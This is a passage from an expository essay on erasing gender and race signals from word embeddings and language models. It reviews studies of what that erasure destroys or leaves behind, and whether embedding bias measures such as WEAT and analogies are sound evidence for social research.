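| philosophy | sociology |
| policing | victimology |
| grumpy | crabby |
| wife | husband |

"Goddess" may be as enthusiastic as "genius", but "genius" probably helps a professor's career more. The last pair looks reversed because students writing about a male professor mention his wife, so "wife" leans towards men in these reviews even though it means a woman. A list of gendered words based on dictionary definitions would have missed this.

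Some words that leaned towards women, such as "unprofessionally", "unbalanced", "invasive" and "unsafe", had no good counterpart on the other side. Their closest match was always "inappropriate", and removing gender explained little of the distance between them. Schmidt took this to mean that students have a richer vocabulary for calling women unprofessional than for criticising men in the same way. Words that leaned towards men showed no comparable pattern.

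The results are more suggestive than conclusive. The list also contains pairs that are hard to interpret, such as "evan" and "nonverbal", and Schmidt had no survey or other outside measure to check the pairs against. Some pairs may reflect what women and men teach rather than how students see them. For example, "surgeon" and "nurse" are not synonyms, and a professor of nursing will get reviews that mention nurses.

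Even so, Schmidt's study shows that removing gender from a word embedding can produce evidence about gender. This worked because Schmidt kept both versions of the embedding. The original showed which words were associated with women or men, and the edited one showed which words were similar once gender was removed. With only the edited version, Schmidt could have seen that "bossy" and "arrogant" were similar, but not that students applied them differently to women and men. Schmidt also says that the method does not free language from gender, since it makes the analyst "hyperfixate" on it.

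### Removing a nuisance

A researcher may also want to remove a signal that has nothing to do with the research question. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a political scientist who collects senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills and uses a computer to group them by topic. The computer may put most tweets in some groups and most summaries in others, because the two kinds of text differ in style. A tweet announcing a forum on immigration should be grouped with the summary of a border security bill, but it ends up with tweets about other subjects.

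Here, the source of a text is a confounder, meaning something that distorts the comparison the researcher wants to make. Fan and colleagues model each document's vector as a sum of parts. In a simplified version, $t$ stands for the topic and $c$ for the source, so the similarity of two documents is

$$(t_1+c_1)\cdot(t_2+c_2)=t_1\cdot t_2+t_1\cdot c_2+c_1\cdot t_2+c_1\cdot c_2$$

Only the first term measures what the political scientist cares about. Suppose it is 0.5 for two documents on the same topic and 0 otherwise, the last term is 0.3 for two documents from the same source and −0.3 otherwise, and the middle terms are zero. A tweet and a bill about immigration then have a similarity of 0.2, while two tweets on unrelated topics have a similarity of 0.3. Without the source terms, the scores are 0.5 and 0, so the immigration documents are rated as more similar than the unrelated tweets.

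Fan and colleagues removed the source using LEACE, the erasure method that developers also use to hide gender, and tested ten embedding models. In a collection that combined bills, executive orders and newspaper articles, erasure made the computer's groups agree better with human-assigned topics. For the model MiniLM, the purity of the groups, a measure of how far each one contains a single topic, rose from 0.269 to 0.411.

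They also removed language from summaries of Swiss court cases, which exist in German, French and Italian. The task was to find the same case in another language. Recall@1 is the share of searches in which the right document comes first:

| Search task | Model | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | E5-large | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| Swiss cases, French and Italian | E5-large | 0.831 | 0.983 |
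| Swiss cases, German and Italian | MiniLM | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| US Supreme Court cases, Wikipedia and LexisNexis | E5-large | 0.209 | 0.381 |

E5-large's embeddings evidently contained enough information to match the same case in German and Italian, but differences between the languages hid the match. MiniLM, trained mainly on English, improved very little because erasure cannot add information that a model lacks. Across the document-matching tests, the gains were largest where a single direction accounted for much of the variation in the embedding, probably because that direction often represented language or source.

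Fan and colleagues then checked for side effects by applying erasers trained on their own texts to standard tests of legal search, news search and sentence similarity. The scores did not fall. When they removed the main directions of variation instead of using LEACE, performance on the general tests dropped sharply. Their results are good evidence that careful erasure leaves most of an embedding usable. They do not show that the erased information is worthless, because none of those tests required knowing where a text came from. A researcher comparing how politicians write in tweets and in bills, for example, would need the information that the eraser removed.

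The method requires a label for every document, so it cannot remove a confounder that nobody has recorded. It also did not improve searches among English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a few articles.

### One corpus, opposite decisions

Fan and colleagues list authors' traits among the possible confounders and mention that stylistic markers linked to gender can distort comparisons. They did not test gender, but the same reasoning applies. One of them, Elliott Ash, also worked on the study of judges' gender slant, which measured the association between gender and careers. That association could be a distraction for a researcher looking for opinions on the same legal question.

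Schmidt's professor reviews allow a more direct comparison, because different questions about the same texts call for different treatment:

| Question about the reviews | Role of the professor's gender | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Which students describe the same problem with a course? | Nuisance | Complaints about women and men become easier to match |
| Do students describe women and men differently? | Object of study | The difference disappears from the measure |
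| Which words serve the same purpose for women and men? | Object of study | Similar words become visible, if the researcher also keeps the original |

The operation is the same in every row. A university that wants to group complaints about unclear grading can reasonably ignore whether students wrote "he" or "she". But if a sociologist wants to know whether students judge women more harshly, the same operation would create a false impression of equality.

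Fan and colleagues warn that erasing an attribute may also change wanted content correlated with it, even when the attribute itself is a nuisance. If women teach most of a university's nursing courses and men teach most of its engineering courses, removing gender will also remove part of the difference between nursing and engineering. A complaint about hospital placements could then move closer to one about laboratory equipment, although the two have little in common.

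## What removal destroys and what it leaves behind

Supporters and opponents of removing gender and race signals by default disagree partly about what else removal destroys. Supporters expect the rest of the model to stay almost unchanged, while opponents expect other useful information to be lost too. Experiments since 2019 give some support to each side, but they also show that the usual methods leave much of the targeted information in place.

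### Stereotyped words still cluster

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two debiased embeddings, the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had trained GN-GloVe to concentrate most gender information in the last number of each vector, so that developers could drop that number.

For each embedding, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards men, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. In the news embedding, these included "petite" and "sassy" for women and "burly" and "rookie" for men. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the 1,000 vectors into two groups by closeness, without giving it any information about gender. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to label 4,000 others.

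| Words matched to their original gender | Google News | Hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into two groups | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Guessing would give about 50% in both tests.

The arithmetic of neutralizing explains why so much survives. Take two neutral words with vectors $\vec u$ and $\vec w$ of length one, and call their gender projections $u_g$ and $w_g$. After neutralizing, their similarity is

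$$\cos(\vec u',\vec w')=\frac{\vec u\cdot\vec w-u_g w_g}{\sqrt{(1-u_g^2)(1-w_g^2)}}$$

If "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.6 and each has a projection of 0.3 on the gender direction, removing that direction lowers their similarity to (0.6 − 0.09) / 0.91, or 0.56, so they remain close. Most words change less, since the average projection for occupations in the news embedding was 0.08. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

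Gonen and Goldberg used this observation to define a second measure of bias, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that leaned towards one gender in the original embedding. For professions, this share correlated with the original gender projection at 0.747 before hard debiasing and 0.606 afterwards. In GN-GloVe, the correlation fell only from 0.820 to 0.792. They also reran three WEAT comparisons from Caliskan and colleagues on the debiased vectors. These tested whether male and female first names were associated differently with career and family words, mathematics and arts words, and science and arts words. All three associations were still statistically significant in both embeddings, although the science and arts result was only just significant after hard debiasing (p = 0.047).

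An employer cannot assume that a debiased embedding is safe. A classifier trained on past hiring decisions can learn to give CVs higher scores for words that are common in men's CVs, and then do the same for similar words that weren't in its training data, even if no CV contains "he" or "she". Gonen and Goldberg consider this a more likely source of discrimination than the analogies that made the problem famous.

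A researcher who downloads the same file has the opposite problem, because the gender projection of "nurse" is zero even though much of the association remains among the word's neighbours. The neighbour measure is hard to use instead, because Gonen and Goldberg relied on the original embedding to decide which neighbours counted as male or female. Someone with only the debiased file would have to supply a list of words already known to be feminine. That may be reasonable for news articles from the 2010s, but a historian studying books from the 1910s is partly trying to find out which words were feminine.

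Some of the clustering probably reflects subject matter too. The male-leaning words included "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery", and the female-leaning ones included "sew" and "watercolors". Sports words would lie close together even if writers mentioned female and male athletes equally often. No method can separate them without damaging what the embedding represents about sport, so a perfect score on this test would be evidence of that damage.

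### Removing more directions disturbs more words

If one direction is not enough, an engineer can remove several. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, measured what this costs in three static embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText. They took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", found the main directions along which these differences vary, and removed those directions one after another:

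$$\vec v\,'=\vec v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\vec v\cdot \vec u_i)\,\vec u_i$$

The directions $\vec u_1, \vec u_2, \ldots$ are ordered from strongest to weakest. The first accounted for about 48% of the variation among the pairs, the first five for nearly 80%, and the first ten for more than 93%.

After each removal they checked how many of a word's nearest neighbours were still there:

$$\text{stability}(w)=\frac{\lvert\,\text{neighbours before}\,\cap\,\text{neighbours after}\,\rvert}{k_n}$$

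where $k_n$ is the number of neighbours considered. If seven of the ten words closest to "nurse" are still among its ten closest after the edit, the stability is 0.7.

Removing the first direction brought direct bias, the average gender projection of neutral words, close to zero in all three embeddings, and removing more directions made almost no further difference. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the measure uses almost the same direction that the edit deletes. The WEAT scores are more informative. They fell slowly and unevenly as more directions were removed, sometimes rising again, and the pattern differed between embeddings. When Kresin and colleagues removed single directions and left the others in place, no one direction had much effect on WEAT. Each additional removal also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and the neighbourhoods became less stable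 overall.

Removing the second, fifth and tenth directions therefore does some damage without dependably reducing bias. This is also a reason for caution about the benchmark scores that hardly changed after hard debiasing in 2016. A benchmark averages over many word pairs, so its score can hold steady while the neighbours of a particular word change, and a sociologist studying the word "bossy" relies on that word's neighbours.

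The study is small. It grew out of a graduate course, covers three static embeddings and reports most of its results as curves on a common scale. Kresin and colleagues did not test whether removing directions unrelated to gender does similar damage, so some of the damage may come from removing any direction at all. The later directions may also capture quirks of individual word pairs, such as the legal sense of "grandfather", more than gender. The damage also depends on the method, since LEACE removes only one direction for gender.

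### Silencing gender neurons in a language model

The best evidence that removal damages other information comes from language models. Veloso and Schütze built GKnow, a collection of 91,490 short prompts that separates factual from stereotypical gender, and used 6,992 of them. One factual prompt is "The sister is nice, isn't", which the model should continue with "she". One stereotyped prompt is "The nurse is nice, isn't", where continuing with "she" would reflect only a stereotype.

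They first looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour on a task. To find them, they compared the model's internal activity on a prompt with its activity on an altered version, and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in the answer. They then tested each task's circuit on the other tasks. The circuits did not separate fact from stereotype, the distinction that matters most to people. In Llama 3.1, circuits found with stereotyped nouns recovered most of the performance on factual tasks, and circuits found with nouns such as "sister" did the same for stereotyped tasks. Prompts based on first names had the most distinctive circuit. The form of the answer also mattered a little, since circuits for naming a gender transferred better to other gender-naming tasks than to choosing pronouns.

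The same overlap appears in single neurons, the small units whose outputs a model combines. One neuron in OLMo makes words such as "spokesman", "handsome" and "Brothers" more likely and "she", "her" and "woman" less likely. It was among the important neurons for choosing a pronoun after factually gendered nouns such as "sister", first names, and stereotyped nouns such as "nurse". Switching it off to reduce stereotyped pronouns for nurses also weakens the model's ability to choose the correct pronoun for a sister.

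Veloso and Schütze then measured this effect. They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to stereotyped predictions, as an engineer trying to reduce bias would, and silenced the top 10 or 50 by fixing their output at zero. The table gives average probabilities for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, where the neutral answer is "they" or "person":

| Prompt and answer | Unedited | 10 neurons silenced | 50 neurons silenced |
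|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped prompt, stereotypical gender | 67.7% | 63.6% | 47.0% |
| Stereotyped prompt, opposite gender | 28.9% | 26.4% | 23.8% |
| Stereotyped prompt, neutral answer | 3.4% | 10.0% | 29.2% |
| Factual prompt, correct gender | 91.5% | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| Factual prompt, opposite gender | 7.2% | 7.9% | 12.4% |
| Factual prompt, neutral answer | 1.3% | 2.0% | 7.8% |

Silencing 50 neurons removed more than half a point of factual gender for every point of stereotype. On stereotyped prompts, most of the change was towards neutral words, which many developers would welcome. On factual prompts, the probability of the wrong gender rose by about five percentage points. Before the edit, the model ranked the correct answer first on every factual prompt; afterwards, it ranked the opposite gender first on 5.5% of them and a neutral word first on another 5%.

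StereoSet, a widely used bias test, would not have revealed the loss. It offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an irrelevant ending for each sentence, and it counts a weaker preference for the stereotypical ending as progress. A model that had lost the meaning of "sister" could still score very well, because no question requires it. Silencing 50 neurons lowered the probability of StereoSet's stereotypical endings from 65.3% to 62.6%. The change was too small to be statistically significant, but a team using only this test would have seen a slight improvement and no sign of the loss.

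On DiFair, however, a benchmark that does include factual cues, editing only 10 neurons weakened knowledge the model needed and did almost nothing about the bias. In sentences that specify someone's gender, where a wide gap between the probabilities of male and female words is correct, the gap narrowed from 45.6 to 40.3 points. In sentences without such cues, where the gap should be small, it went from 6.5 to 5.8 points, which could be chance.

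Veloso and Schütze tested two fairly small models, only in English and on stereotypes about occupations and character traits. Some of the test sets were also small, such as the 49 gender-specific sentences from DiFair. Silencing neurons is less precise than erasing a direction, so these figures do not carry over to LEACE or to the edits in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment. Those edits barely lowered some models' scores on a broad test of knowledge, but few questions on that kind of test depend on a person's gender, so it may also miss this kind of damage.

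### Can word patterns separate stereotype from meaning?

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that such entanglement is unavoidable given how the models learn. The argument starts with three statements that are all true, statistically, of nurses in the United States:

- Nurses work in health care.
- Nurses tend to wear blue on the job.
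- At formal events, nurses tend to wear dresses.

The first association is part of the word's meaning. The second is a fact about the world, and nobody minds if a person or a computer uses it to guess who is a nurse. The third is also a fact about the world, but it would be offensive to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

A language model learns by adjusting its numbers to make the words in its training text as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises

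$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where $w_i$ is the word that actually comes next. "Hospital" often appears near "nurse" because of what nurses are, and "she" often appears there because of how society distributes jobs. The formula rewards the model for predicting either word, and it contains nothing that marks one pattern as a definition and the other as a stereotype.

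Models also learn indirect connections, which makes the patterns harder to separate afterwards. In Resnik's example, texts rarely mention *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae together, but both often appear with "outnumbered", so a model can link the two. A model can link "nurse" and "receptionist" in the same way, through words that appear with both, which fits Gonen and Goldberg's finding that the words stay close after the gender direction is removed. Resnik compares reducing bias in such a model to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else.

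The argument is convincing about the training formula but less convincing about what a model can learn from it. Writers use "male nurse" fairly often and have little reason to write "male sister", so word patterns give a model some evidence that "sister" settles a person's gender and "nurse" does not. Unedited Llama 3.1 seems to use such evidence, since it gave the expected gender a probability of 91.5% on factual prompts and 67.7% on stereotyped ones. Resnik could answer that this is only a difference of degree. If nearly all nurses in the training text were women, the two figures might be almost the same, even though the meaning of "nurse" would not have changed.

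Resnik admits to having no proof that models fail to encode the distinction, and asks critics for a counterargument or for evidence from inside a model. The evidence has to come from inside because a model can answer direct questions fairly and still contain the bias. Resnik suggests building models that represent a word's stable meaning separately from what people convey by it in a particular context. Until such models exist, people have to make the distinction.

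### Methods that try to keep factual gender

Several methods rely on people to specify which words should keep their gender information. In an early example, *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) divided words into four classes: feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotypical. A neural network then learned new vectors that kept the gender of the feminine and masculine words, removed it from the neutral and stereotypical ones, and still allowed a second network to rebuild the original vectors.

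The test used sets of four word pairs, such as "waiter–waitress", "doctor–nurse", "dog–cat" and "cup–lid", and checked which pair's difference was most similar to the difference between "he" and "she". The correct choice is the pair that differs in gender by definition. On 40 sets built from pairs not used in training, ordinary GloVe was right 57.5% of the time. Hard debiasing lowered this to 25% and made the stereotyped pair the most frequent choice. The new method was right 65% of the time. These figures are uncertain because the 40 sets involve only two definitional pairs, and on all 440 sets hard debiasing did slightly better than ordinary GloVe. But they suggest that hard debiasing can damage the factual gender information it aims to preserve.

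Limisiewicz and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their method, Dual Debiasing, collects a model's internal vectors for prompts about 219 stereotyped professions and for prompts about 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". It then measures how strongly each dimension is related to stereotypes and to factual gender. Ordinary LEACE would erase every dimension related to stereotypes. Dual Debiasing keeps those that are related much more strongly to factual gender, and a threshold sets how much stronger that relation must be.

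To see what remained, they related the model's choice of pronoun to human scores for how stereotyped ($x_s$) and how factually gendered ($x_f$) each noun is:

$$P(\text{he})-P(\text{she})=a_s x_s+a_f x_f+b_0$$

The coefficient $a_s$ measures the influence of stereotypes, which should fall, and $a_f$ the influence of factual gender, which should not.

| Model and method | Stereotype ($a_s$) | Factual gender ($a_f$) |
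|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, unedited | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Llama 2 13B, edited with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dual Debiasing | 0.119 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3 8B, edited with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dual Debiasing | 0.140 | 0.209 |

In both models, Dual Debiasing roughly halved the influence of stereotypes but also cut the influence of factual gender by more than a third. LEACE removed more of both. In the edited layers of Llama 2, Dual Debiasing erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes and 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. In theory, erasing one signal leaves another untouched if the two occupy separate dimensions and are otherwise unrelated. Limisiewicz and colleagues drop that guarantee because real models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

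Their measurements still provide some of the internal evidence that Resnik asks for. Factual gender was concentrated in relatively few dimensions, each strongly related to it, while stereotypes were spread thinly over many. The two signals overlap but are distributed differently, so researchers can partly separate them once people have labelled examples of each.

Losing factual gender causes practical problems in translation. Czech marks gender in most job titles, so a translator has to choose a form. In an unedited translation model, accuracy for men and women in Czech differed by 2.1 points. Editing the model with LEACE reduced its reliance on stereotypes but widened that gap to 17.7 points. With Dual Debiasing, using a threshold that preserved more factual gender, the gap was 7.2 points, but more of the stereotype remained.

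### Editing one stereotype at a time

Another method is knowledge editing. Researchers developed it to correct single facts in a model, such as the name of an orchestra's new conductor, and some now use it on single stereotypes. In *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) find the layer that contributes most to a biased prediction and attach a small extra network there. They train this network to make a stereotyped statement and its counterpart equally likely, while penalising changes to other predictions.

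They also built a test of what survives, using statements about social groups that nobody should neutralise, such as "My mom gives birth to me." In the table, a bias score of 50 means that the model prefers stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements equally often, and the other columns give the share of facts for which BERT's prediction did not change:

| Method | Gender bias score | Gender facts kept | Race bias score | Race facts kept |
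|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited BERT | 60.3 | 100% | 57.0 | 100% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 56.7 | 66.7% | 57.4 | 100% |
| Auto-Debias | 59.7 | 58.3% | 55.4 | 50.0% |
| ROME, a general fact editor | 60.0 | 97.2% | 56.4 | 87.8% |
| The new method (FAST) | 51.2 | 95.8% | 51.9 | 89.6% |

Most older methods lost many facts and reduced bias only modestly. When iterative nullspace projection kept all the facts about race, it did not reduce the bias. FAST did well on both measures in BERT but less well in Llama 2, where it kept 78.6% of the facts and lowered the gender bias score from 66.3 to 55.7. When Chen and colleagues switched off the main penalty for changing other predictions, BERT's gender bias score improved to an almost perfect 50.03, but the model kept only 44% of the facts, a loss the bias score does not measure.

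*BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains small networks to calculate changes to a model's weights. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, this moved the bias score for gender from 72.3 to 49.2 and for race from 65.0 to 53.5. However, the share of comparisons in which the model ranked a meaningful sentence above nonsense such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys" fell by 13.4 points on the gender examples and 11.8 on the race examples. The paper reports little to no effect on general ability. Most of its results on general question-answering tests support this, although accuracy on one test fell from 70% to 65%. The 13-point drop on the sentences closest to the edit is harder to reconcile with that claim.

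These two studies are thin evidence about race. Nobody has a list of racial equivalents to "king" and "sister". Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write their facts about social groups, and people then checked them. A method can keep all of those facts and still lose information about race that neither GPT-4 nor the checkers included.

### Why keeping factual gender does not help a scholar of stereotypes

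These methods preserve gender in words such as "sister", which addresses an engineer's objection to removal but not a historian's. Kaneko and Bollegala class 166 professions as stereotypical, and their method aims to remove all gender information from them. Garg and colleagues and Kozlowski and colleagues needed the gender associations of such words for their research. Historians already know that queens were women in 1910, but an embedding can help to show how strongly writers of the time associated nursing with women.

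The better a debiasing method separates meaning from stereotype, the less useful the resulting model is for research on stereotypes. Hard debiasing leaves traces of the stereotype among a word's neighbours. A method that separated meaning from stereotype perfectly would erase those traces too and keep only what a dictionary already records.

The lists also rely on one society's view of what counts as a stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that English speakers associate "doctor" with men, while the association is weaker or reversed in many Slavic and Baltic languages. In 2021, women made up more than 70% of doctors in Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia, but only 36% in the United States. A list compiled from American ratings would remove an American stereotype from Latvian text. It would also treat an occupation the same way in books from the 1900s and the 1990s, although historians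 want to measure the change between those decades.

### The missing replication test

No published study appears to have rerun an analysis from history or sociology on debiased vectors to check whether its conclusion still held. The nearest precedent is *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), which used a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and news text to compare the gender associations of occupations with official UK employment statistics. It then debiased the vectors by projection and measured how far the associations shrank, but its purpose was to test how well debiasing works. Gonen and Goldberg's three WEAT comparisons are another partial precedent, but they covered only one period and used no outside data.

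Researchers could run the missing test now, because the decade embeddings, the census figures and the code for hard debiasing are all available. For each decade, they would keep one unedited copy of the embedding and edit three others, using hard debiasing, LEACE and a nonlinear eraser. They would also remove a random direction from a fifth copy to measure how much damage comes from deleting any direction at all.

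Repeating the original gender measure would be pointless because hard debiasing sets it to zero by construction. A more useful test would check whether a researcher could recover the finding another way. For instance, a program could be trained on half of the occupations to predict the share of women in the census from each occupation's vector, then tested on the other half. Its accuracy would give a rough upper limit on how much gender information remains, though the program might succeed partly by recognising that an occupation involves health care or heavy machinery.

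| Published finding | Analysis to repeat on the edited vectors | Result that would count as survival |
|---|---|---|
| The share of women explains 46% of the variation in occupations' gender bias | Predict the census share of held-out occupations | Nearly as accurate as with the unedited vectors |
| Adjectives' gender associations changed sharply between the 1960s and 1970s | Compare decades using neighbours or first names | A break in the same place |
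| Projections on a class dimension match survey ratings, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.60 | Build the class dimension again and repeat the comparison | About the same correlations |

The first analysis should also cover gender associations that census data don't account for. Garg and colleagues looked at occupations that the embedding placed closer to women, or to men, than workforce figures would predict, and found that crowd workers' stereotypes tended to differ from the figures in the same direction. These differences are smaller and noisier than the main pattern, so removing gender signals would probably erase them first.

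The class comparison tests whether removing gender also damages information about class. If the correlations stayed about the same, a sociologist of class could use a gender-debiased embedding with little concern, and removal would mainly harm research on gender. If they fell by more than they do when a random direction is removed, even researchers with no interest in gender would have reason to ask for the original embedding.

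## Whether the associations are sound evidence in the first place

The case for keeping gender and race signals depends on whether they measure something about society. A critic can deny that they do on several grounds. The standard test can show bias in words that have none, the famous analogies depend on a rule in the software, and an apparent measure of racism may only reflect how often people mention certain names. The texts also come disproportionately from young men. Even a perfect measurement of those texts would only place words on a line between "he" and "she", which is not what scholars of gender mean by gender. If the critic is right, deleting the signals would do very little harm to research.

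### A test that can find bias in "door"

WEAT compares words by cosine similarity, and Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that this makes its results depend on how common the words are. They start from the table of co-occurrences that an embedding compresses, and call a word $w$ unbiased with respect to a pair such as "male" and "female" if its entries in the table are the same for both. When the embedding reproduces the table exactly, this means that $\vec w\cdot\vec x=\vec w\cdot\vec y$, where $\vec x$ and $\vec y$ are the vectors of the pair.

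WEAT divides these products by the vectors' lengths before comparing them. For an unbiased word, the result is

$$\cos(\vec w,\vec x)-\cos(\vec w,\vec y)=\frac{\vec w\cdot\vec x}{\|\vec w\|}\left(\frac{1}{\|\vec x\|}-\frac{1}{\|\vec y\|}\right)$$

If a word $\vec w$ has the same nonzero dot product with two attribute words $\vec x$ and $\vec y$, its cosines with them are equal only if $\vec x$ and $\vec y$ have the same length. A vector's length depends on how often the word occurs, so the two attribute words have to be equally common. Suppose that "door" has length 1 and a product of 0.6 with both attribute words, whose lengths are 2 and 3. The cosines are then 0.3 and 0.2, and WEAT gives an association of 0.1 that is not in the text.

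Very short word lists cause another problem. If each list contains one word, and the two target words have associations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the effect size is

$$d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{(s_1-s_2)^2/4}}=\pm 2$$

The effect is therefore always as large as it can be, however small the difference. The p-value is no help, because there are only two ways to divide two words, so it can only be 0 or 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to get opposite results for the same two objects:

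| Attribute words | Effect size | p-value | WEAT's result for "door" and "curtain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more male |
| woman, man | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more female |
| girlish, boyish | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |

These examples are contrived, and published tests use longer lists. Ethayarajh and colleagues also accept that pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora. Their proof is a bigger problem for tests that use names or lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, because the frequencies of those words can differ a lot. It shows that WEAT can find an association where none exists. WEAT can also exaggerate a real association, depending on which words are more common.

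They recommend another measure, the relational inner product association. This is the projection of a word on the gender direction, without dividing by the word's length. It has a counterpart in the co-occurrence counts, so they could compare the gender association of each word in a corpus with its association in the embedding. They did this for a word2vec embedding of Wikipedia, where negative values lean towards women:

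| Word or group | In the corpus | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 neutral words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The embedding left neutral words about as gendered as they were in the training text but strengthened the gender associations of stereotyped words. The association for "architect" switched from one gender to the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the strengthening to indirect links between words that share many neighbours.

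This is partly what a sociologist wants, since direct counts miss such links. But it means a projection does not show how often writers linked a word with women. A change between two decades, measured the same way, is better evidence than the size of any one value. The comparison with the corpus is also approximate, because it relies on two estimated constants.

### Analogies that could not come out fair

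Analogies have done more than any other result to make biased embeddings famous, but they are poor evidence. To complete "$a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to", the usual method looks for the word $d$ with the highest value of

$$\cos(\vec d,\vec c)-\cos(\vec d,\vec a)+\cos(\vec d,\vec b)$$

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the standard code never returns $a$, $b$ or $c$. It therefore cannot produce "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", which is the answer one would hope for from an unbiased embedding. When they lifted the restriction on the Google News embedding, the answers changed:

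| Query | Standard code | Restriction lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to | homemaker | computer programmer |

The new answers do not prove that the embedding is unbiased, because the unrestricted method provides little evidence about bias either way. When the method was allowed to return words from the question, its accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because it returned one of them, as in "man is to king as woman is to king".

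Nissim and colleagues also found that researchers had selected striking results. In the first version of their paper on racial bias, Manzini and colleagues accidentally reversed the question, so they reported the opposite of their actual result, "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the mistake and later published other examples, including "black is to homeless as caucasian is to servicemen". When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce this one, "servicemen" ranked about 212th on average, far below "homeless" and "unemployed", though they could not be sure they were using the same formula. A researcher who searches that far down a list can find support for almost any association.

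This criticism barely affects the historical studies, which measure distances and projections instead of using analogies. Nissim et al. themselves say that embeddings encode human biases, and they cite Garg et al. and Kozlowski et al. as evidence.

### When rare names look like hostility

The most serious measurement problem concerns race. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tested whether WEAT could detect which parts of the United States are more prejudiced. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas. They trained a shared word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, then made a copy for each area and trained it further on 500,000 tweets from that area. They ran WEAT on each copy with the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues had used. They repeated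 the procedure five times and averaged the scores.

They then compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation in the same areas. In the table, 0.23 means that an area whose WEAT score is one standard deviation higher tends to be 0.23 standard deviations higher on the other measure:

| Measure | No controls | Controlling for share of Black residents | Controlling for frequency of Black names |
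|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Stated preference for White people | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All five associations in the first column are statistically significant, and the first two seem to support WEAT. The other three are in the wrong direction, since areas with more apparent bias had less resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. Once the researchers controlled for how often tweets used Black names relative to White ones, none was significant.

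Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embeddings tend to place words near others of similar frequency, so rare names end up closer to unpleasant words. Where few Black people live, fewer tweets mention Black names, and the WEAT score rises even if nobody has written anything hostile. Controls for poverty, education, population and region did not reveal the problem.

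Van Loon and colleagues write that name frequency explains all of the associations. This slightly overstates the result for segregation, whose coefficient was the same whether they controlled for names or for residents. For implicit bias, though, controlling for names removed three-quarters of the association.

The result also casts doubt on the association Caliskan and colleagues found in web text between European American names and pleasant words, because they used the same name lists and African American names were rare there too. It cannot show how much of that association was due to frequency, since the corpus and the algorithm were different. Histories based on surnames need the same check. If Asian surnames became more common in American books as immigration grew, some of their movement away from words such as "barbaric" could be due to that increase in frequency.

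Van Loon and colleagues recommend controlling for name frequency or using vectors designed to ignore it. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes the related step of rescaling the vectors before the test, because their uneven spread can distort cosine similarity.

### Where embeddings agree with surveys

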